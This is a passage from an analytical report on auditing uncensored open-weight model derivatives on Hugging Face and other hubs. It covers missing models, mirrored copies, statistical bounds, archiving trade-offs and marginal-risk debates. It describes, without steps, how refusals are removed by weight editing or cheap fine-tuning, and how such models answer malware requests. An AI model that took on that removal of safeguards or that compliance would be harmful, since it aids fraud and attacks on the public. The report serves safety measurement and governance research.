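The 2024 study attributes its 95 missing repositories to deletion or renaming. But renamed repositories normally redirect, and private ones return the same error as deleted ones, so many of the 95 may have been private. Poorly documented models may disappear more often. In the study's random sample of 379 releases for which software had found no training dataset, three (0.8%) were inaccessible. This is weak evidence, because two of the three belonged to the same account.

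Comparing lists of popular models doesn't measure deletion. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), about half of the list of the thousand most popular models changed from one snapshot to the next. Many of the models that dropped off later returned, so they had lost popularity rather than left the hub. An audit of the most-downloaded models therefore goes out of date quickly even if nobody deletes anything.

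Losing even a small share of models can bias an audit's result if unsafe models are more likely to disappear. Suppose an auditor lists 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe, and 50 disappear before the test. If 30 of those 50 were unsafe, the auditor would find 70 unsafe models among the remaining 950, or 7.4% instead of 10%.

Moderation on Hugging Face could put some models out of auditors' reach, though probably only to a limited extent. Lin and colleagues report that the platform reviews models in response to user complaints and doesn't search for uncensored models itself. Of the 11,598 models the researchers flagged, 1,916 (16.5%) carried a "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which they take as a sign that the platform had found a breach of its content policy. The labelled models were still on the hub, so auditors could still reach them.

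### Copies on other platforms

Deleting a model from Hugging Face doesn't delete the copies people have already made. Lin and colleagues searched five other platforms for the names and authors of their 11,598 flagged models and found 3,826 of the models (33%) on at least one.

| Platform | Flagged models found | Share of the 11,598 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCSG | 2,473 | 21.3% |
| ModelScope | 1,670 | 14.4% |
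| Kaggle | 83 | 0.7% |
| John Snow Labs | 78 | 0.7% |
| WiseModel | 1 | under 0.1% |

The rows add up to 4,305 because some models are on more than one platform. According to the model cards on those platforms, the copies came directly from Hugging Face.

Lin and colleagues present the 33% as contamination of other platforms by uncensored models. The figure is good evidence that copies exist, but weaker evidence that uncensored models spread especially easily. Some smaller platforms, including OpenCSG and Kaggle, mirror models from Hugging Face to make their collections more attractive. A platform that mirrors a fifth of all models will hold about a fifth of the uncensored ones. To show that uncensored models spread more than others, the researchers would have needed to search for a similar set of ordinary models. Their list also includes well-known original releases that never had safety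 training, and many platforms would want to host these.

Matching by name misses renamed copies, and it counts a repository with the right name and author even if the files inside have changed.

The search also couldn't find models that were never on Hugging Face, because it began with a list from there. To find those, an auditor needs a separate list from each platform. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) checked whether software could search 15 popular hubs in full, among other conditions. Five met them all: Hugging Face, OpenCSG, ModelScope, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. Some of the other ten may have failed only because they don't support running custom code while a model loads, which wouldn't matter for an audit of refusals. OpenCSG and ModelScope account for 96% of the copies in the table, so adding them would be a sensible first extension of an audit.

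Commercial catalogues can also keep a model available after its author has left the hub. According to SC Media, the Palo Alto Networks researchers found models from deleted Hugging Face accounts in catalogues run by Google and Microsoft. Google has since begun scanning daily for deleted accounts and stops customers from deploying models from them.

Offline sharing is the hardest kind to measure. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 that mentioned a total of 61 uncensored models. But they searched for words taken from the names of models they had already found on Hugging Face, so they would have missed any model that members passed around privately under an unfamiliar name. Horwitz and colleagues say that companies and research laboratories hold many more models in private repositories than the public hubs do, but they give no count.

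### Worst-case bounds

An auditor can still limit how far the unreachable models could change a result, without knowing anything about them. The lowest possible share of unsafe models assumes that every unreachable model is safe, and the highest assumes that every one is unsafe. If the auditor can reach a fraction *r* of the models, and a fraction *p* of those are unsafe, then

lowest share = *rp*

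highest share = *rp* + (1 − *r*).

If an audit reaches 80% of models and finds 20% of those unsafe, then 0.8 × 20% = 16% of all models are known to be unsafe. The 20% of models it did not reach could all be safe or all be unsafe, so the true share of unsafe models lies between 16% and 36%.

The width of this range is the unreachable fraction, 1 − *r*, so testing more of the reachable models doesn't narrow it. If the 20% came from 300 random tests, sampling error would widen the range by about 3.6 points at each end, to roughly 12% to 40%.

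Extra assumptions about the unreachable models do narrow the range.

| Assumption about the unreachable models | Range for all models |
|---|---|
| None | 16% to 36% |
| Unsafe at least as often as reachable models | 20% to 36% |
| Unsafe between half and twice as often | 18% to 24% |
| Unsafe exactly as often | 20% |

An auditor who reports a plain 20% for the whole population has made the last assumption, often without saying so. The second assumption would be wrong if most of the unreachable models were broken, though it may look cautious. The third gives a usefully narrow range, but the auditor needs a reason to choose half and twice as the limits.

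Auditing some of the unreachable models is more convincing than making assumptions about them. Suppose half of the unreachable models are gated, and the auditor gets access to all of these and finds 30% unsafe. The known unsafe models then make up 16% + 3% = 19% of the total, and 10% of all models remain unreachable. The overall unsafe share is therefore between 19% and 29%, with no assumption about the remaining models.

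For the download-weighted share, the width of the range is the unreachable models' share of downloads. This could be small if they are obscure fine-tunes, but large if they include a few popular gated models. The same audit can therefore give a narrow range for one share and a wide range for the other.

Calculating the range also requires *r*, which depends on the total number of models. An auditor can calculate *r* for a defined list, such as every model with a public page on 1 March. Ordinary deletion during a study, at about 0.2%, would widen the range by only 0.2 points. An auditor cannot calculate *r* for models that are private, offline or on unlisted platforms, because their total number is unknown.

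### Estimating the total from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many models exist when no list is complete. Biologists developed the idea for animals: they mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. An auditor can use two separately compiled lists of unsafe models instead. If list A has *a* models, list B has *b*, and *m* are on both, the estimated total is

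*N* = *ab*/*m*.

If list A has 1,000 unsafe models and list B has 800, with 400 on both, then list A contains half of list B. If list A also contains half of all unsafe models, the total is 1,000/0.5 = 2,000. The two lists together contain 1,400 different models, so 600 would be on neither.

This reasoning assumes that a model on list A is no more or less likely than any other to be on list B. That assumption is unlikely to hold for lists compiled from model cards, tags and names, because models with detailed cards are easier to find by any of these methods than models with empty ones. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models on the hub in October 2022 had cards, and that these received 90.5% of the downloads. The documented models were therefore also the ones people were most likely to notice and include in a directory.

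The next table shows the effect in an invented population of 2,000 unsafe models, half of them well documented. List A includes 80% of the well-documented models and 20% of the others, and list B includes 70% and 10%. The lists are independent within each group.

| | Well documented | Poorly documented | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| On list A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
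| On list B | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| On both | 560 | 20 | 580 |
| Estimate, *ab*/*m* | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,379 |

The lists are as long as before, but they now have 580 models in common instead of 400, because both draw more heavily from the same half of the population. The estimate falls to 1,379. An auditor would conclude that about 160 models were on neither list, when the real number is 780.

Estimating each group separately gives the right answer, but the estimate for poorly documented models depends on only 20 models that appear on both lists, so it is uncertain by about a third in either direction. Separate estimates still miss models that had no chance of being on either list, such as private ones.

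Applying the formula to two published lists would not give a reliable total, even with the correct overlap, because the lists differ. Lin and colleagues flagged 11,598 models, and *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 12,182, excluding the harmful datasets that bring its full list to 12,360 repositories. The estimate would be about 23,500 if 6,000 models were on both lists, and about 47,100 if only 3,000 were.

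Lin and colleagues' data end on 1 July 2025, while 10a Labs' count runs to March 2026. A model uploaded between those dates could be only on the later list, and one deleted between them could be only on the earlier. The lists also use different definitions. An original release from Mistral belongs on Lin and colleagues' list but not on 10a Labs', because 10a Labs looked for deliberately altered models. Both differences reduce the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimate too high.

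Other features of the lists push the estimate down. Both teams relied heavily on keyword searches, so they probably found many of the same well-labelled models and missed many of the same unlabelled ones. 10a Labs also used Chinese and Japanese terms and listed everything from 15 prolific producers. These steps would have found some models the other search missed, but only those from known accounts or with suggestive labels. The totals don't show whether the upward or downward errors are larger. Adding Sokhansanj's repositories would introduce a third definition.

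Researchers with all the lists could fix some of this by keeping only models uploaded before July 2025, checking which still existed at the later date, applying one definition to every entry, and matching files as well as names. Both lists would still depend on labels.

A random sample solves that problem for models with a public page. Suppose a keyword list contains 1,000 confirmed unsafe models. An auditor draws models uniformly at random from the whole hub, runs them and finds 50 unsafe ones, 20 of which are on the list. The list therefore covers about 40% of unsafe models, which suggests a total of about 2,500. Because the sample was chosen by chance alone, how well a model is documented can't bias the overlap. But the sample contains only 50 unsafe models, so the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 1,900 to 3,800.

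### Better records, and what they cost

The cheapest remedy is to save a dated copy of the hub's metadata. Laufer and colleagues collected metadata for 1.86 million models, in consultation with Hugging Face staff, and published it. Lambert and Brand have recorded the metadata and total downloads of every public model daily since July 2025. A researcher could compare consecutive days to see which models disappeared and how many downloads they had, but not why they disappeared.

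The 63,182 repository histories copied in August 2022 take up only about 20 gigabytes, or 0.3 megabytes each on average. That is far too little to hold the weights, so the archive must mostly contain text and references to weight files stored elsewhere. If an owner has since deleted those files, an auditor can still read the model's metadata but can't run the model to test its behaviour.

Saving a hash of each weight file takes little more storage than saving metadata. A common type of hash is 32 bytes long, so the hashes for the 5.6 million model files that *ZipLLM* checked would fit in about 180 megabytes. If a model disappears from Hugging Face and a file with the same hash turns up on ModelScope, the auditor knows it is the same file and can test it there. Nobody can rebuild the weights from a hash, so saving hashes doesn't preserve harmful models. However, a hash can't identify a copy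 that somebody has quantized again.

Keeping the weights lets other researchers repeat an audit. Storage is affordable, since a sample of 300 models of 14 gigabytes each would need 4.2 terabytes. A stronger objection than cost is that the archive would preserve models that were removed for good reason. An owner might delete a model after discovering that it can repeat private messages from its training data, or the platform might remove one that produces illegal material. A leak from the archive would put these models back into circulation.

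Auditors can reduce this risk by restricting access and deleting the weights after a fixed period. They can also keep the models' replies instead of the weights. Other researchers could then regrade the replies with a better grader, but couldn't send the models new requests. Some of the replies would be harmful too, so they would also need secure storage.

Publishing the list of unsafe models involves a similar trade-off. Lin and colleagues planned to release theirs, which would let others check it and measure its overlap with other lists. But such a list could help people find uncensored models. A third party could compare two confidential lists and publish only the size of the overlap, which is all that capture-recapture needs from the comparison.

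Auditors can access gated models only if the owners or the platform cooperate. Organisations on paid plans can already give a user access to a whole collection of their gated models at once, so approving an audit team need not take much work. But owners who expect a bad result may refuse, which would make the audited models look safer than gated models in general. Hugging Face could give approved researchers access to every gated model, but this would break its assurance to owners that they control access. Some owners also have legitimate reasons to restrict access, such as showing early research models to a few colleagues before a wider release.

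Hugging Face can count the missing models better than any outsider. It presumably knows how many repositories are private, how many disappeared last month and which of those it removed itself. It has shared data with researchers before, including internal download logs with Longpre and colleagues and historical counts with Lambert and Brand. It could publish monthly totals of gated, private, disabled and deleted models without naming any of them, and auditors could use these totals to calculate *r*.

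Detailed logs raise a stronger privacy objection than totals do. Hugging Face already offers publishers on its most expensive plan anonymised records of individual requests for their own models. Similar records for uncensored models would show researchers how many separate people download them. But if only three people downloaded a model, someone who knows when one of them was online might identify that person even without a name. Combining rarely downloaded models into larger groups would reduce the risk, but it would also hide individual models that an auditor may want to study.

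Any arrangement of this kind also depends on the platform's continued consent. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, it promised that the hub would stay open to every model builder, but that promise does not cover data or gated access for auditors. If the rules on gating, removal or research access change under the new owner, a rise in the measured share of unsafe models could reflect a change in which models auditors can reach. Auditors could check for this by recording the rules in force with each snapshot.

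## From audit results to claims about ecosystem-wide risk

An audit of a good sample of derivatives measures how often those models answer harmful test requests. Readers often want to know other things, such as whether unsafe derivatives are becoming more common or whether they hurt anybody. Each of these questions needs its own kind of study.

### Six claims and the studies they need

| Claim | Study that could support it | Weaker evidence that people offer instead |
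|---|---|---|
| Unsafe derivatives exist | A test of one derivative, with replies that a person has checked | A suggestive name or tag |
| A given share of derivatives are unsafe | A random sample from a defined list, with a range for unreachable models | A long list of suspicious models |
| A given share of downloads go to unsafe derivatives | A random sample weighted by downloads | The total downloads of suspicious models |
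| The share is rising | Random samples from two dates, drawn and tested in the same way | A growing number of labelled models |
| The modification caused the change | A comparison with the confirmed parent under the same settings, or controlled training | A comparison with unrelated models |
| People suffer more harm as a result | A comparison of harm with and without the derivatives | Compliance rates |

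Claims lower in the table generally need more evidence, but an auditor doesn't have to establish them in order. Testing one derivative against its parent can show what the last change did to that model, even if nobody knows what share of the hub is unsafe.

Detecting a trend takes larger samples than one might expect. If an auditor tests 300 random derivatives from each of two years and finds 10% unsafe in the earlier year and 15% in the later one, the 5-point rise has a margin of error of 5.3 points, so there may have been no rise. With 1,000 models from each year, the margin would be 2.9 points. The auditor also has to use the same requests and grader for both samples, because a stricter grader in the second year could produce an apparent rise by itself.

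To study harm, researchers have to look beyond the models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one approach, which starts by estimating the risk of a specific scenario, such as a cyberattack, when no language models are involved. This baseline is drawn from historical rates, case studies, incident reports and expert review. The next step is to estimate how much risk the models add.

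A human-uplift study measures people's abilities directly. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), such studies typically compare a model's help with what people can find through internet searches. A study of derivatives would need at least three groups attempting the same harmless stand-in task: one with web search alone, one with the base model, and one with the derivative. The difference between the last two groups' results would show what the modification adds. Researchers would still need evidence on actual misuse, because the study wouldn't show how many people would use the added ability to hurt someone.

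### A tenfold rise in labels

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, illustrates how hard it is to establish a trend. It reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models with refusals removed by weight editing, compared with about 600 in 2024. The story doesn't give the hub's size at either date or explain the counting method. If these are counts of labelled repositories, the rise has at least three possible explanations.

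The whole hub also grew. According to AI World's dates and Hugging Face's count, it had about one million models at the end of 2024 and roughly 2.5 million in May 2026. As a share of the hub, labelled models would then have risen fourfold, from roughly 600 to 2,400 per million, while their number rose tenfold.

Copies could account for more of the growth. In the 10a Labs count of uncensored models, each original had 2.4 compressed copies on average. If that ratio was the same in 2024, copying would not affect the growth rate. But if each original had only one copy in 2024, the 600 repositories held 300 originals and the 6,000 held about 1,765, so the number of originals rose about sixfold while the number of repositories rose tenfold.

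Labelling habits may also have changed. A maker who edited a model's weights might have called the result "uncensored" in early 2024 but used the newer name for the method in 2026. If, for example, 700 edited originals had only the older label in 2024, the true number would have risen from 1,000 to 1,765 while the hub grew two and a half times, so their share of the hub would have fallen.

These figures for copies and labels are invented, and a real increase is quite plausible. According to the NPR story, new software lets people without specialist skills edit a model in minutes, and it has become more popular since February 2026. Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that growth slowed in the months before August 2025, but its data end before that software became more popular. An auditor could settle the question by sampling models at random from both years, including unlabelled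 ones, counting copies of the same model once, and running each distinct model.

### From a test score to harm

The argument that audits reveal a danger to the public usually has five premises:

1. The tested models represent the rest.
2. A model that complies in a test gives usable harmful help.
3. Downloads track use.
4. Some users intend harm or suffer it.
5. The derivative adds to what the base model or other sources already offer.

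If all five are true, derivatives on the hub cause harm that would not otherwise happen. How much harm depends on the numbers behind each premise. For deliberate misuse, a rough formula is

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the derivative − success rate without it).

Suppose 100,000 people use unsafe derivatives and one in a thousand tries to defraud somebody. If 12 of these 100 attempts succeed, but 10 would have succeeded with web search or another model, the derivatives add two frauds. Counting all 12 would overstate the effect sixfold. If only two would have succeeded without them, the derivatives add ten. The formula leaves out people who would never have tried without a model's encouragement, and users whom the model harms by accident.

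#### Whether the tested models are typical

The size and consistency of the differences between modified models and controls are the best evidence that the tested models represent others. Sokhansanj's modified models complied with harmful requests about four times as often as his controls, and he argues that the consistency of this pattern across model families supports generalising to other uncensored models.

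The main objection is that the auditor chose the models by rule from a list of suspicious ones. His reply works for models that somebody has deliberately altered in a similar way, since the next one would probably behave similarly. It doesn't extend to the rest of the hub, because a consistent effect among altered models doesn't show how many models people have altered. Models that can't be reached add to the uncertainty.

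#### Whether compliance means usable help

In Lin and colleagues' study, two language models rated replies and gave uncensored models high harmfulness scores, but neither checked whether the instructions would work. For example, a reply about malware can look dangerous even if its code doesn't run.

The requests also varied in seriousness. The uncensored models answered 89% of requests about malware, 81% of those about political campaigning and 53% of those for tailored financial advice. These categories come from model providers' lists of prohibited uses. Help with a campaign leaflet or an investment plan is often harmless and easy to get elsewhere, but an overall compliance rate gives such requests the same weight as requests about malware.

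A related objection is that altering a model may make it less capable. Sokhansanj answers that modified models seldom fail, since only about 3% of their responses were errors or nonsense. But a coherent response can still be wrong, and Han and Takahashi found lower general ability in all four groups of published fine-tunes they tested.

Even a small model can write the fluent text a fraudster needs for a convincing letter. A weak model may also be enough for part of a harder task. Sokhansanj cites researchers who developed ransomware by getting a basic version from an uncensored model and improving it with a more capable model that had safeguards. It is therefore fairly safe to assume that a model's output is usable for fraud and harassment, but auditors need to check technical help for accuracy before they call it usable.

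#### Whether downloads track use

Lambert and Brand found that downloads follow the same broad trends as other measures of use, but only for prominent models. Researchers studying uncensored models have looked directly for their use in applications and hosting services.

Lin and colleagues searched five general directories of AI applications for words suggesting uncensored services, and took every listing from two directories of adult chatbots. This produced 853 web applications, and they kept the 188 that they confirmed offered uncensored text generation. They then tried to identify the models behind these applications from settings pages, online discussions and network traffic, and succeeded for 65. Of these, 52 used at least one open model that the researchers classed as uncensored.

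This is good evidence that people build services on such models. It also shows that a download count can be a poor measure of use. Eighteen of the 52 applications used the same model. One erotic role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, according to its discussion platform, but its operator may have needed to download each model only once.

The 52 applications can't show how common such services are among AI applications in general, because the researchers searched only for those that advertised an uncensored service. Even among the 188, the share that used an uncensored model is uncertain. It would be 28% if none of the 123 applications with unidentified models used one, and 93% if all of them did.

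The figure also doesn't show how much people use the uncensored models. About 71% of the 52 applications also offered censored or closed models, and many conversations may have used those instead. Because Lin and colleagues define "uncensored" broadly, some applications may not use an altered model.

The paper's introduction gives 173 as the number of uncensored models behind the applications, but its detailed account gives 173 as the number of distinct open models, of which 98 were uncensored. The figure of 98 is more likely to be right because the paper shows how it was reached.

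On GitHub, the same team found 229 applications that used uncensored models. They considered most benign and classed 14 as malicious, all for role-play or storytelling that they labelled not safe for work. That label covers more than erotic content, since one of the 14 imitates Hitler's way of speaking and can produce hateful speeches. Many developers evidently use uncensored models for ordinary purposes, such as processing documents, though people who use them for crime are unlikely to say so in a public repository.

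In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter and concluded that cloud hosting of uncensored models is rare. His check shows that they were rare in one large catalogue, but it counted models rather than requests, so it didn't measure how much traffic that one model had. It also couldn't detect applications whose operators run models on rented servers.

Sokhansanj replies that anyone who runs a model on a private server must first download the weights, so Hugging Face still records the use. That is true of operators who download from the hub, but each can serve thousands of customers from one recorded download. His finding is therefore compatible with the 52 applications, since uncensored models can be scarce in a general catalogue and still be common in services built around them.

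#### Whether users intend or suffer harm

The evidence of harmful intent is mostly individual cases. The NPR story describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, one user wanted to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended software that removes refusals. Of the 32 listings that Lin and colleagues found on underground forums, about 20 promoted applications and the rest shared advice on building them.

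Lin and colleagues classed 43 of the 52 web applications as malicious, but that count includes erotic role-play and storytelling, much of which is lawful between adults in many countries. Ten of the 52 offered help with hacking or malicious code. However, Lin and colleagues also cite a press report that users of one role-play service had written prompts describing child sexual abuse, some of which the operator has since begun to remove.

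A few cases can't establish a rate of misuse, and someone who boasts in a chat room may have done nothing. There are also legitimate uses, and the people NPR interviewed mentioned cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that tracking the spread, use and effects of open models is difficult. People can run them on their own computers, where nobody else sees the requests, so investigators would miss many cases.

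*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. That is too strong for some harms. A catastrophic attack would be noticed, so the absence of one is some evidence that the models available until now are safe in this respect, though not that more capable ones will be. Victims of small frauds rarely learn which model wrote the message, so the lack of recorded cases is only weak evidence that such frauds are rare, but it also gives no grounds for assuming that there are many.

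A model can harm its own user, even one with no criminal intent. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US-government-supported centre for counterterrorism, told NPR that he worries more about models cheerfully encouraging an isolated person than about the information they provide. A refusal test records whether the model answered, but not whether it encouraged the user to go further, so an audit of this risk would need longer conversations.

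#### What the derivative adds

A derivative adds little risk if its base model already answers the same requests. In Lin and colleagues' tests, compressed and merged models mostly behaved like their bases, while edited and fine-tuned models answered far more requests than their bases did. For these, the harder comparison is with what a determined person could do without the uploaded model.

Someone with the necessary skill could alter the base model themselves. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. A ready-made derivative saves such a person some time and money, but it offers much more to someone who lacks the skill.

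If easy-to-use software lets anybody remove a model's refusals in minutes, an uploaded derivative adds little risk beyond that of the base model, but releasing the base model becomes riskier because its refusals no longer stop anyone. Whether to blame the upload or the original release then depends on whether we compare against a world without the upload or one without the base model, and much of the debate about open models concerns which comparison to use.

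### Two readings of the same evidence

#### Access at this scale as a reason to act

Thousands of models that refuse very few requests are free to download, and nobody can recall the copies or monitor how people use them on their own machines. By the time researchers have measured the harm, many people will already have the models that caused it.

Waiting also becomes riskier as the models improve. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the leading closed ones. According to the NPR story, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year. The story adds that the most advanced closed models are starting to get good at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. If open models gain the same skills, removing their refusals will matter more than it did in 2024.

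A supporter of early action can accept that the probability of serious harm is unknown. If a precaution has a total downside of *C* and prevents a loss *L* with probability *p*, it is worth taking when *pL* is greater than *C*. When *L* is large and *C* is small, even a small *p* is enough. This is a good argument for monitoring and testing models before release, but a much weaker one for banning open weights, because *C* would then include the research, competition and private use that the ban prevents.

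#### Only added harm counts

Counting accessible models doesn't measure harm, because people may already have had the same help from other sources. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore focus on marginal risk, the extra risk that open models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. The right-hand column applies their six-step framework to an invented case, a derivative that writes fraudulent emails.

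| Step | Question for the email case |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would send the emails, to whom, and with what resources? |
| Measure the existing risk | How much email fraud happens without open models? |
| Describe the existing defences | How many fraudulent emails do spam filters already stop? |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Do fraudsters with the derivative deceive more people than those without it? |
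| Judge how easily defences could adapt | Could better filters stop the additional emails? |
| State the uncertainty and assumptions | Would a cheaper or more capable model change the answer? |

An audit of refusals can only partly complete the fourth step, and it provides almost nothing for the second, third and fifth. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the framework and found six incomplete. They stress that the incomplete studies aren't necessarily wrong, but can't by themselves show that open models increase the risk to society.

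In one of the two cases they worked through, software that finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk low in February 2024 because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. That judgement assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence doesn't change dramatically. Recent progress in writing exploits is a reason to repeat the analysis.

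Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with photo-editing software, but fine-tuned image models made it much easier for non-experts to produce them of a specific person. There were documented victims, and good defences seemed hard to find. They concluded that a crackdown on models tailored for this purpose is feasible and warranted. Assessing marginal risk can therefore support acting against derivatives as well as leaving them alone. However, their evidence concerns image generators and doesn't transfer to text models that merely refuse less.

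#### Which baseline to use

Later critics mostly accept that comparison is useful but dispute what to compare with. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several baselines, including human performance, the world at an earlier date and a company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds developers' safety policies inconsistent about whether to compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

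Suppose each of ten successive models raises some risk by 5% over the one before. A developer who compares each model only with its predecessor could approve all ten, although the total risk has grown by 63%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which overall risk rises undetected. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* calls it a slippery slope to base decisions about open releases on comparisons with earlier ones.

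The concern also applies to companies that compare themselves with competitors. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind's framework formally allows the company to justify a deployment by citing marginal risk relative to competitors. GovAI counters that a model can add harm even if it is no worse than its rivals. Accidents, such as bad health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users, so another unsafe model leads to more accidents if it attracts more users overall.

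On a model hub, the baseline for judging added risk should depend on the decision. A moderator considering whether to remove one of 6,000 similar derivatives should ask what people could still get without it, which may be nearly the same thing. But a hub setting a policy for all 6,000 should compare itself with a hub that has none of them. If it assessed each model against the other 5,999, it could conclude that none of them adds risk, even if together they make misuse much easier.

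No one has made that comparison for text derivatives. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations don't systematically compare open models with existing alternatives. Added harm is the right test for burdensome restrictions, but the fact that no one has measured it doesn't show that it is zero.

### Decisions that need only the weaker claims

Many practical decisions don't depend on settling this debate. The table gives the strongest claim that each one needs.

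| Decision | Who makes it | Claim it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a derivative that breaks the hub's rules | Hub | This particular derivative breaks them |
| Test an open model's worst-case behaviour before release | Developer | Unsafe derivatives exist |
| Build the capacity to monitor open models | Regulator | Unsafe derivatives exist, and their effects are uncertain |
| Direct moderators to the most widely downloaded unsafe models | Hub | Which unsafe models have the most downloads |
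| Expand moderation because the problem is growing | Hub | The share is rising |
| Warn users that a kind of fine-tuning weakens refusals | Developer | The modification caused the change |
| Restrict open weights in general | Regulator | People suffer more harm as a result, and it outweighs the benefits |

The *Singapore Consensus* recommends that developers analyse the potential harms of open models under malicious fine-tuning, because somebody can alter a model after release. One demonstration is enough to establish that, so a developer doesn't need to know whether 1% or 20% of existing derivatives are unsafe before doing the analysis. The share might affect how much effort the developer puts into making refusals harder to remove.

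A hub can likewise enforce its rules one model at a time. According to the NPR story, the *International AI Safety Report* says that platforms can limit access to models trained specifically for harmful purposes. The hub needs good evidence about each model it acts on, because a name or a tag can mislead, but it doesn't need an estimate for the whole ecosystem. To claim that removals make people safer, it has to find out whether users simply move to another copy.

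*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* describes a 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The report still recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open-weight models and to act as they become more capable. That recommendation did not require proof of harm, because uncertainty about harm is a reason to fund better evidence.

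General restrictions need the strongest evidence because they also affect people who use open models harmlessly. Kapoor and colleagues warn that developers of open models may be unable to comply with rules that make them responsible for later uses, since they can't monitor or prohibit those uses. They also acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit. One benefit they describe is that more people can decide what a model may say, rather than only a few companies. Even with an accurate measure of the added harm, a regulator would still have to judge how much of it to accept in exchange for that freedom.
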